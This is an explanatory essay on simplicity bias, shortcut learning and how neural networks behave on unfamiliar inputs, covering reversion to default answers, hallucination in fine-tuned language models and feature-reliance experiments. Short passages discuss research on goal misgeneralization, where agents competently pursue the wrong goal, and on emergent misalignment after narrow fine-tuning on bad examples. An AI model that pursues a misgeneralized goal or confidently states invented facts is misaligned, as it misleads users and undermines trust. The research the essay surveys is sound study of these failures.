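# Simplicity Bias and How Models Behave Outside Their Training Data

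## The question and the terms it needs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural-network training to find simple functions among those that fit the training data. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The trained network computes a function, which assigns an output to every possible input, such as an image or a passage of text. Usually an enormous number of other functions would have fit the examples equally well, and simplicity bias is one account of which function training finds.

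Much of the interest in the bias comes from its benefits. A simple rule that fits many examples will probably fit more examples of the same kind. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that researchers praise the bias for this reason, but regard it as mostly unwelcome once the inputs change, since the simplest rule may have little to do with the task. People who worry about such changes often ask whether a network will fall back on familiar behavior or confidently apply a wrong rule. Whether these are two different outcomes depends on what "familiar" means.

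### Inside and outside the training distribution

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs its training examples come from, together with how often each kind of input occurs. If farmers supply the pictures for an animal classifier, cows on grass will be common in its training distribution, cows on snow rare, and cows on a beach almost absent. Developers normally test a model on examples they set aside at random before training. These come from the same distribution, so a high score is good evidence that the model will do well on future pictures from the same farmers, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on pictures from other people.

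An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is improbable or impossible under the training distribution. For the farmers' classifier, the term covers both a cow on a beach and a page of sheet music. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that dividing inputs into in-distribution and OOD is too coarse, and that one should ask how far an input lies from the training distribution.

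The kind of change matters too. Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish several kinds, using the example of a system that recognizes the people in an office. A colleague may arrive in a party costume that appears nowhere in the training pictures, so one property of the input takes a new value. Person A may put on person B's jacket, so the face and the jacket both appear in the training pictures and only the combination is new. A third colleague may wear a mask to defeat the system, which makes the input a deliberate worst case. Networks probably don't handle all of these alike, and some of the disagreement about OOD behavior comes from people having different changes in mind.

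### Two rules that fit the same examples

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example that is useful for nearly everything that follows. The task is to label pictures of stars and moons. In every training picture, stars appear in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least two rules now give the correct label every time:

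- the shape rule, which depends on the outline of the object;
- the location rule, which depends only on the corner it occupies.

The shape rule and the location rule agree on all the training pictures, and on any test pictures from the same distribution. But for a star in the top left corner, the shape rule gives "star" and the location rule gives "moon".

Underspecification means that several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a more formal definition. Let *P* be the training distribution, *F* the set of functions that a given type of network can compute, and *F\** the subset of *F* whose expected loss on *P* is about as low as possible. The problem is underspecified if *F\** has many members. These functions all perform about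 equally well on *P*. Underspecification matters when they behave differently elsewhere, because a procedure that checks only performance on *P* cannot identify the function its designers wanted.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution but not on the task the designers had in mind. Location is a shortcut here only because people think of stars and moons as shapes. For someone sorting pictures by layout, shape would be the shortcut. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that when two properties line up perfectly in the training data, no training method can determine from those data alone which one the designers meant. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a few pictures in which shape and location don't line up.

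Some shortcuts fit the training data better than the intended rule, rather than equally well. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have rested on facts missing from the image. A rule that uses the ink can therefore be more accurate on the training distribution than any rule that ignores it. Minimizing loss then conflicts with the intended task, and even a learner with no simplicity bias would end up using the ink.

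### What the prior decides

When several functions fit the training examples equally well, the learner's prior determines which one it learns. The prior is what a learner favors before it is trained on the data in question, and it can come from the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or earlier training. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) gives one exact version. If a network's weights are drawn at random, as they would be before training, the prior *P(f)* is the probability that the network computes the function *f*.

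Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then connects the prior to the training set *S*. For any rule *A*,

P(A | S) = P(S | A) × P(A) / P(S).

The term P(S | A), the likelihood, is the probability of the labels in *S* if *A* is the true rule. Writing the same formula for a rival rule *B* and dividing one by the other removes P(S):

**P(A | S) / P(B | S) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(S | A) / P(S | B)]**

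In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If *A* and *B* both reproduce every label in *S*, each likelihood is 1, so the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If the labels contain some random errors, both likelihoods drop below 1, but the ratio is still 1 because the two rules give the same answer on every example. This holds whether *S* has ten pictures or ten million, as long as the rules agree on all of them.

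The prior decides which rule is more probable only while the data fit both rules equally well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the prior odds are 8 to 1 in favor of location over shape, and every label has a 1% chance of being wrong. A million pictures of the usual kind, on which the two rules agree, leave the odds at 8 to 1. Then one more picture is added, showing a star in the top left corner with the label "star". That label has probability 0.99 under the shape rule and 0.01 under the location rule. The odds for location become 8 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.08, which is roughly 12 to 1 in favor of shape. Four such pictures would reverse even prior odds of a million to one.

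Mingard and colleagues use this calculation, which networks do not themselves carry out, to approximate how often training from different random starting weights ends at each function. If the approximation holds, odds of 8 to 1 mean that about one training run in nine would arrive at the shape rule. This fits the concern of D'Amour and colleagues that two runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce models with equal test scores but different behavior in use.

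A prior of this sort rules nothing out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls it a "soft inductive bias", meaning that the learner keeps a wide range of functions available and ranks those that fit equally well. The alternative is a hard restriction, such as the one built into a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. Geirhos and colleagues observe that this design prevents the network from taking the location shortcut. A fully connected network has a separate weight for each pixel, so it can compute a rule about corners.

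Simplicity bias is the claim that the prior assigns higher probability to simple functions than to complex ones. Mingard and colleagues argue that the prior falls off roughly as 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function. A function whose shortest program is three bits shorter than another's would then have prior odds of 8 to 1 over it. Taking logarithms expresses Bayes' rule in bits. Each function has a description length, which is the bits needed to write it down plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the data, and the function with the shorter total has the higher posterior probability. If two functions make the same errors, the one that takes fewer bits to write down is more probable.

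*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), following the physicist David MacKay, places the preference for simplicity in the likelihood ratio, so it doesn't need to be written into the prior. This is consistent with what was said above about ties, because the two accounts compare different things. *A* and *B* were single, complete rules, while MacKay's hypotheses are families of rules with some settings left open. The family "the label depends on the corner" has 16 members, because there are four corners and two possible labels for each. One of the 16 fits the training pictures. The family "the label depends on the shape" has four members, and one fits. If belief spreads evenly within each family, the families have likelihoods of 1/16 and 1/4, and the ratio favors shape by 4 to 1. Anyone who compares the two surviving rules directly has to include that factor of four in the prior.

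By this measure, shape is the simpler rule. But it is much harder for a fully connected network to recognize an outline anywhere in a picture than to check which corner is lit. There are several measures of simplicity, and they can rank the same two rules in opposite orders.

Earlier training can also supply the prior. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a toy example in which a language model trains on chat transcripts that express preferences among cheeses. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American things. Since the transcripts fit both, what the model learned beforehand can determine which value it learns from them.

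### Confidence

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each possible answer, and these probabilities add up to 1. Its confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. With only "star" and "moon" to choose from, confidence runs from 0.5, an even split, to 1.

A network can be confident in a wrong answer. Training raises the probability of the correct label on the training examples, and if a rule never fails on them, the loss keeps falling as the network's confidence approaches 1. The loss doesn't depend on what the network does with pictures unlike the training examples. A network that follows the location rule could label the star in the top left corner a moon with confidence 0.99, and nothing in its training record would reveal the problem.

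### What "familiar behavior" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things. One is a default answer, an output that hardly depends on the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) have this in mind in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They define the best possible default as the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the mix of labels in the training data. With equal numbers of stars and moons, the default is 50% each. If 95% of the training pictures were stars, it would be "star" with confidence 0.95, whatever the picture showed. "Default" therefore doesn't always mean "unsure", because a default has low confidence only when the training labels are varied.

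Familiar behavior can also mean that a model keeps following the rule that worked in training after the situation has changed. Its output still depends on the input, and it sometimes acts very competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the equivalent for agents that learn by reward. In a new environment, such an agent may keep its skills, such as avoiding obstacles, but head for the wrong place. The paper contrasts this with an agent that stops doing anything useful, and suggests that the capable agent may be more dangerous.

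The remaining meaning applies only to models that have been fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The base model is the model before fine-tuning. On an input far from the fine-tuning data, familiar behavior may mean doing what the base model would have done. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has a framing that suits this meaning. It studies models that behave badly across many topics after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, and it relates the bad behavior on each prompt to the prompt's distance from those examples. A prompt far from the fine-tuning data can still be ordinary relative to the base model's much larger training set, so "unfamiliar" needs a reference point here too.

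Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on medical questions, always with one-line answers, and a user then asks it about pruning roses. A stock reply that it would give to any odd question is a default answer. A one-line reply about roses carries over the rule from fine-tuning. A long, chatty reply like those it gave before fine-tuning is a return to the base model. These replies differ, but each could fairly be called familiar.

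The answer to the original question therefore depends on what "familiar behavior" means. If it means a default answer, then falling back on it is different from confidently applying a wrong rule, at least when the default is an unsure answer. If it means the rule learned in training, a model can do both at once. The network that labels the misplaced star a moon is applying the same rule it used throughout training, and it is confidently wrong. If it means the base model's behavior, returning to it may or may not be harmless, depending on the base model.

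There are three views of what usually happens when a network is given inputs unlike its training data. Kang and colleagues hold that as inputs move away from the training distribution, the network's outputs tend to drift toward a default answer. Geirhos and colleagues, in their work on shortcuts, hold that the network keeps applying whatever convenient rule fit the training data, even where that rule no longer holds. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, hold that simplicity bias has no fixed effect, because the amount and makeup of the training data determine which rule fits well enough to justify its complexity.

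## The view that unfamiliar inputs push networks toward a default answer

In experiments, Kang and colleagues found that a neural network's outputs usually became more alike as the inputs moved away from the training distribution. The outputs also tended to approach the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best possible default answer, a pattern they call "reversion to the OCS". Many researchers expect networks to behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs and to give wrong answers with high confidence, but Kang and colleagues think this is too pessimistic for inputs with many dimensions, such as images and text.

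For *N* training examples with labels y₁ to y_N and a loss function *L*, the OCS is

**f\* = the value of f that minimizes (1/N) × Σ L(f, yᵢ)**

The inputs don't appear in the formula, so the OCS depends only on the labels and the loss. Suppose a network estimates ages from photographs, and its training set contains three people aged 20, 30 and 70. With squared error, the OCS is the average age, 40. Some networks output a bell curve instead of a single number, and a Gaussian loss penalizes them when the true age is improbable under that curve. Their OCS is a curve centered on 40 with a standard deviation of about 22 years, much wider than a good estimate for any one face. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the OCS is the proportion of each label in the training set.

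### The evidence for reversion

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each network on somewhat different data. They tested a network trained on photographs of objects with sketches of the same kinds of objects, and a network trained on images of skin lesions with images from patients in other countries. Other tests used blurred faces, noisy images, and product reviews by new reviewers. The range of inputs changed between training and testing, but the correct label for any given input stayed the same. The experiments used cross-entropy, squared error, and Gaussian losses. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was a transformer.

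To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a separate, simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The OOD score is the average probability that this classifier gives to "test set" on the test examples. A score of 0.5 means that it can't tell the two sets apart, and a score of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. As the outcome, they measured the distance between the network's outputs and the OCS.

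As the OOD score rose, the outputs moved closer to the OCS fairly consistently across losses, architectures and kinds of distribution shift. Networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted a *larger* variance on OOD inputs, as reversion to the OCS implies. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that OOD inputs simply shrink all of a network's outputs, which in a classifier would also look like lower confidence.

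Both measurements have limitations. The OOD score measures how easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart, not how hard the new one is. A test set of only brown cows would get a high score even though the farmers' animal classifier would probably do well on it. The distance to the OCS is an average over a test set, so Kang and colleagues warn that it is informative only when the test sets have similar mixes of labels.

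The evidence on transformers is more limited than the summary "convolutional networks and transformers" suggests, because it comes from only one dataset, the product reviews. Kang and colleagues kept only the OOD reviews that the model had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could produce some of the movement toward the OCS.

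They also report two cases where reversion failed. The first involved adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to cause mistakes. A classifier's outputs were further from the OCS on adversarial images of handwritten digits than on ordinary ones. The second involved the network that estimated ages. Blurring the faces pushed its outputs toward the OCS, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, pushed them away and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise made the faces less like the training data overall but strengthened the one feature that the network relied on.

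### How the input's signal fades

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, called features. It multiplies them by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a list of constants *b*, called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ. If φ(x) stands for the features that reach the layer when the input is *x*, the layer computes σ(Wφ(x) + b). Within that layer, only Wφ(x) depends on the input. Kang and colleagues explain reversion as follows:

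1. After training, *W* responds strongly to only a few directions, meaning a few particular combinations of features. The features of training inputs lie mostly along these directions.
2. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside them, so Wφ(x) is smaller.
3. The next layer receives a weaker signal and loses part of it in the same way, so the losses compound.
4. By the last layers, the biases outweigh what remains of the signal. The output is then close to what the biases would produce on their own, which is close to the OCS.

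The loss can compound quickly. Suppose each of five layers passes on only 60% as much signal for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one. After the fifth layer, the unfamiliar input's signal would be about 8% as strong as the familiar one's (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08).

Kang and colleagues measured these quantities in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of ten kinds of objects. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the pictures, a smaller share of the features lay along the directions that *W* responds to, and Wφ(x) shrank in the later layers. They also calculated what the network would output if no signal reached one of its last layers, and the result closely matched the OCS. A larger network trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs of everyday things, showed the same pattern. The failures also fit the explanation, since adversarial inputs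 and impulse noise both produced larger features than ordinary inputs.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, accept reversion as a counterexample to their claim that networks' outputs diverge outside the training data. They now restrict that claim to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalization layers, which rescale the features inside a network. In their view, normalization and the conversion of a classifier's scores into probabilities help explain why other networks don't diverge. But bounded outputs can't fully explain reversion, because a classifier that is 99.9% sure of a wrong answer also has bounded outputs and is nowhere near the OCS. Kang and colleagues also found the same shrinking signal in small networks without normalization layers. The signal doesn't always shrink, however, since some networks provably become ever more confident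 far from the data.

### What the theorem adds

Kang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the weights respond to so few directions. They consider a simplified network that sorts inputs into two classes and has no bias terms, and they assume that training proceeds in infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that such training tends toward the network with the smallest weights that still puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed margin.

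Keeping weights small favors matrices of low rank, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix responds to. If a matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and ignores the rest, its squared weights add up to 9. If it stretches ten directions by 3, they add up to 90, but a signal along any one of those directions comes out no stronger. A network can therefore send a strong signal through many layers with smaller weights if each layer uses very few directions. Kang and colleagues argue that in a deep and wide enough network, every layer comes close to rank one.

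A network with nearly rank-one layers is simple in the sense that its output depends on very few combinations of features. The theorem implies, roughly, that an unfamiliar input can produce a large output only if its features line up with the right direction at every layer. Simplicity bias, which helps the network inside the training distribution, would then make it unresponsive to many inputs outside it.

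The theorem supports this explanation less firmly than the measurements do. It describes what happens if an unfamiliar input's features miss the direction, and Kang and colleagues only hypothesize that they usually do. Their upper limit on the output also contains a term that approaches 1, rather than 0, as the network gets deeper, so the limit alone doesn't guarantee that the output shrinks to 0.

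A fading signal explains why outputs become alike, but not why they settle near the OCS rather than some other constant. To explain this, Kang and colleagues add a bias to the last layer of their simplified network and label the classes +1 and −1. They prove that training makes the bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin examples, the training examples closest to the boundary. With 60 margin examples labeled +1 and 40 labeled −1, the sum is +20, so the bias favors the +1 class. The bias approximates the OCS if the margin examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

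Another possible reason is that networks learn the OCS before they learn anything else. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, prove this for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first. A bias acts like an extra input that equals 1 for every example, which strengthens the pattern all the examples share, the average label. Convolutional networks and human volunteers, who practiced a similar task over three days, went through the same early phase. Rubruck and colleagues connect this to the tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones, a form of simplicity bias, since a constant is one of the simplest functions. Later training might overwrite the early solution, so the result makes reversion more plausible but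 doesn't show that a finished network will revert.

### Missing familiar features

A similar explanation comes from research on detecting when a picture shows a kind of object absent from the training data. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Flagging a picture as novel when its highest logit is low works surprisingly well. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that this simple method works mainly because familiar features are missing, rather than because the network detects new ones.

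Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features rose above a chosen threshold. Pictures of the known classes activated about ten features on average, and pictures of the other four classes only about six. The missing features could have belonged to the backgrounds, so the researchers then blurred the main object in each picture and recorded which features changed. On the novel picture with the lowest top score, features that normally signal the presence of the object accounted for a drop of 6.2 points. Features that normally count against a class when active accounted for 1.1 points, and everything else for less than 0.2. Across 857 novel pictures, the presence features accounted for nearly all of the variation in the score.

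The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a known object will make it look novel. Dietterich and Guyer tested this using AUROC, which here is the probability that the method rates a random novel picture as more novel than a random known one. Guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.67 with clear pictures, but only 0.54 after they blurred the known objects. The hypothesis further predicts that more varied training will help, because it creates more specific features. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, adding 80 classes to the 10 known ones raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

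These experiments concern new kinds of objects, while Kang and colleagues mostly studied familiar kinds in new styles or conditions. But in both cases the features shrink on unfamiliar inputs. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, a network is unlikely to fall back on a default when an input, however unusual, still contains everything the network responds to. Dietterich and Guyer expect their method to miss a novel object that appears next to a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the top score high. In the star-and-moon example, any picture with a lit corner would contain a familiar feature for a network that follows the location rule, so a star in the wrong corner would be unlikely to make the network revert to a default.

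Later work has found weaknesses of this kind. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently confuses new categories with similar training categories. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made of truly new features. These failures may be partly due to information the network discards. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that the small weights a classifier learns suppress information that could separate known classes from unknown ones. They improved detection by using the features from both before and after this suppression. This fits the mechanism that Kang and colleagues describe, in which the unfamiliar part of the signal reaches a layer and the weights then filter it out.

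### When the default is a safe one

Even a network that reliably reverts to the OCS may behave badly, as a game devised by Kang and colleagues shows. A program receives a CIFAR-10 image and either names one of the ten classes or abstains. It scores +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

One way to play is to train a network to predict the reward for each of the eleven options, and then choose the option with the highest prediction. If the classes are equally common, naming any particular class is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is

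**0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5**

The OCS is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the pictures become stranger and the predictions approach these values, abstaining becomes the best option, without anyone having to program this caution separately.

The other way to play is to train an ordinary classifier to predict the correct class and use its top answer. "Abstain" is never the correct label in training, so the OCS assigns 10% probability to each class and none to abstaining. A classifier that has reverted almost completely to the OCS still outputs whichever class is slightly ahead. It tends to revert just as the reward predictor does, but here the result is a reckless guess.

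Kang and colleagues compared the two methods on four datasets. Both methods earned similar rewards on the training distribution. As the data became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and earned increasingly more than the classifier, which almost never abstained. The reward predictor's rewards were also fairly close to those of an idealized policy that had used the new data to determine when abstaining was best.

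The classifier can still be fixed, because its falling confidence is a useful warning. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −4, naming a class breaks even when its probability is 80%, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. If the network's probabilities are accurate, a designer could therefore make the program abstain when no class reaches 80%, though it won't do so unless someone adds that rule. A network that had reverted to 10% per class would be far below the threshold.

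A loss can also make the reward predictor's default unsafe. If a wrong answer lost only 0.05 points instead of 4, naming a class at random would earn 0.055 points on average, and the default would be to guess. Rocha and colleagues also regard reversion to a default as in some respects more dangerous than outputs that grow to absurd values, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer. If an age estimator answered "40" for every badly blurred face, the error could go unnoticed for a long time.

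### Defaults in language models

A language model first trains on a huge amount of text and then goes through fine-tuning, so its default answers could come from either stage. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) traced many of these answers to unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. Kang also led the earlier work on the OCS. A "hallucination" is a plausible but false statement by a language model.

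Fine-tuning data usually include some questions about things the base model knows nothing about. It is hard for the model to learn the right answer to each one, because its earlier training provides no useful associations. But it can still lower the loss by learning what kind of answer such questions tend to have. Kang and colleagues call the best answer of this sort an intelligent "blind guess". Its formula is the same as the OCS formula, except that the sum covers only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. They propose that the model learns this guess and gives it whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

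To test this, they fine-tuned several copies of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, and varied only the answers to unfamiliar questions. One experiment used multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. For familiar questions, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For unfamiliar questions, the first copy's training answers were also spread evenly, while the second copy's were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both copies favored the correct letter. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even split over all four letters, and the second copy's approached half B and half C.

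In another experiment, a model trained to give the true answer to every short trivia question gave wrong answers more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the training data instead had "I don't know" as the answer to each unfamiliar question, the model increasingly said that it didn't know. In a control, the same number of "I don't know" labels went to randomly chosen questions, and that model said "I don't know" about equally often however familiar the question was. So training a model to admit ignorance requires putting the "I don't know" labels on questions it can't answer.

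The principle from the selective-classification game held when Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of sample answers. A correct multiple-choice answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the models increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. They abstained on such questions when abstaining scored 0.

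More recent work supports the practical advice that follows from this. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrote fine-tuning answers to stay within the base model's knowledge. This reduced factual errors in two newer models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. Their most effective method kept only the claims the base model could recall consistently, and also improved the model's refusals of questions it couldn't answer.

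Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can make it worse at questions it could previously answer. They invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a field of study, and taught a small model about some of them, so they controlled what it knew. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. When every training question about one attribute concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had known. Including some known people in those questions reduced the harm considerably.

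Dang and colleagues also looked at the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the next. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. If its answers hardly depended on whom the question was about, they were close to default answers, which would mean that a model can learn to give default answers to familiar questions too.

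There is evidence that some models internally track whether they have information about a subject. Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns of internal activity that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or a film. Changing these patterns could make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* recounts a related finding by Anthropic that refusal is the default response in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that signs of a known entity suppress it. A default like this can operate without the input's signal fading, but it requires the model to recognize only names it can say something true about.

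The clearest evidence against reversion in language models comes from Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies. A model that knew nothing about individuals could still learn how common each employer or birthplace was. They call the best score such a model could achieve the "no knowledge" baseline, which is in effect the OCS for each attribute. Early in training, the models reached this baseline and stayed there for a while, much as Rubruck and colleagues would expect. Then they began to learn facts about individuals.

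As soon as the models began to learn facts about the people in the training data, they also began to confidently name wrong employers and birthplaces for people absent from it. If the models had reverted fully to the default, their predictions for these people would have stayed at the baseline. They were less confident about them than about the people they had trained on, so they may have moved partway toward the default, but the reversion was far from complete.

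At least two explanations could reconcile this with the other results, though the experiment wasn't designed to test either. A stranger's name in an ordinary sentence may not be unfamiliar enough, since the sentence has the same form as thousands in the training data and the features that recall facts may respond almost as usual. Or few people in the training data may have remained unknown to the models by the end of training, so the models never learned what to say about someone they didn't know. In either case, the models were applying a procedure for recalling facts about a person to people they had no facts about.

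## The view that networks apply a simple rule where it no longer holds

The language models that named employers for strangers were still using a procedure that had worked during training. Geirhos and colleagues argue that many neural network failures have this form. They say a network that fails on out-of-distribution inputs has often generalized quite well, but in a way nobody intended. Standard image classifiers label some abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, perhaps because the patterns contain guitar-like curves or lines. A classifier may also label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Neither mistake would happen if every unfamiliar input pushed a network toward a default answer.

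Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small fully connected network on the star-and-moon pictures, and it did learn the location rule. When they moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance.

They note that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. An example's influence on training is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label, so the influence is fifty times weaker at *p* = 0.99 than at *p* = 0.5. Once the location rule gives every training picture the right label with 99% confidence, the loss does little to make the network learn about shape.

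### Scrambling one feature at a time

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. Each input in their synthetic data is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a feature that helps predict one of two labels. They define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

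For a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. For a "5-slab" feature, the two classes occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four cuts. One dataset combines one linear feature with forty-nine 5-slab features, and any one of the 50 predicts the label perfectly.

Each picture in a second, similar dataset joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always appears with a car, and a one with a truck. Shah and colleagues treat the digit as the simple feature and the vehicle as the complex one.

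The researchers scrambled features to find out which ones a trained network used. Scrambling a feature means replacing its value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. The new value is ordinary but no longer connected to the label.

They then measured the AUC, a ranking score like the AUROC that Dietterich and Guyer used. It is 1 if every positive example outscores every negative one. (Shah and colleagues calculate it from precision and recall, but with two equally frequent classes chance is still 0.5.)

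Scrambling the linear feature reduced the AUC from 1 to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 slab features left it at 1. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. Even when the data had 249 slab features and one linear feature, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear one.

Both halves of the test are necessary. The drop to 0.5 shows that the network needs the linear feature, but a network that needed the linear and slab features together would drop too. The second half rules this out, since scrambling the slab features did not hurt performance. The slab features could still have shifted the scores slightly without changing their order, so Shah and colleagues also compared the scores themselves and found essentially the same distribution before and after the scrambling.

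Networks could learn the slab features when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, reaching 100% accuracy with the same number of training examples. Four standard convolutional networks likewise ignored the vehicles in the pictures, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to use.

Such a network should treat a zero joined to a truck just like a zero joined to a car, with equal confidence. If the vehicle is what matters, this is a confident error. It doesn't contradict what Kang and colleagues found, because the digit still produces its usual signal. But it means low confidence isn't a reliable warning when the learned cue is still present in the changed input. Shah and colleagues draw the same conclusion about methods that detect unfamiliar inputs from a network's outputs.

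Relying on one feature also makes a network easy to fool. If a classifier averaged all 50 features, an attacker would have to alter many of them to change its answer. Shah and colleagues found small alterations that each caused errors on many pictures, and over 99% of the alteration fell on the digit.

In another experiment, the simple feature was less accurate than the others. The linear feature carried no information for a tenth of the examples, so a rule based on it alone could be right at most 95% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). The other features were 7-slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on new examples, even after an extensive search over training settings.

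This is hard to reconcile with the odds calculation from the first section, in which every example that the simple rule gets wrong counts against it. The networks classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly, so they probably kept the linear rule and memorized most of its exceptions. At least in this case, they preferred the simple feature even though it fit the training data less well than the alternative. A different amount of training data might have changed which feature they relied on.

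### Color before orientation

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested cues closer to those in ordinary pictures. They used drawings of simple objects that vary in color, scale, shape and orientation. In the training set all four cues changed together, so any one of them was enough to predict which of three classes an object belonged to. For example, every object in the first class might be small, red, square and upright.

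The test set mixed the cues in every combination. For each cue, the researchers calculated how accurate the network would be if that cue defined the correct answer. A network that used only color would score 100% for color and 33%, the rate expected by chance, for each of the others.

A fully connected network and a vision transformer (a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them) nearly matched this pattern. A convolutional network also relied far more on color than on other cues, but it made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The order hardly varied over ten random starting points. When the researchers removed color from the predictive cues, scale became the main cue.

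On photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. None of these cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably used something else as well. Scimeca and colleagues warn that a network may rely on ethnicity even where a less sensitive cue would work equally well.

Their explanation is that rules based on color occupy a much larger share of parameter space, the space of all possible settings of a network's weights. This is close to the prior that Mingard and colleagues define. If most of the settings that fit the training data use color, training will probably end at one of them. Scimeca and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence:

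- They took a network that used color, changed its weights at random, and retrained it on the ambiguous data. It went back to using color even after large changes. Networks that used the other cues gradually switched to color as the changes grew.
- They connected a color network to an orientation network by a path of weight settings that all fit the training data. Color dominated until the path was close to the orientation network.
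- They looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn each cue. Color took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation.

None of these directly measures the share of parameter space. The retraining experiment also ranks shape above scale, while the convolutional network preferred scale to shape. The explanation therefore fits the extremes, color and orientation, better than the cues in between.

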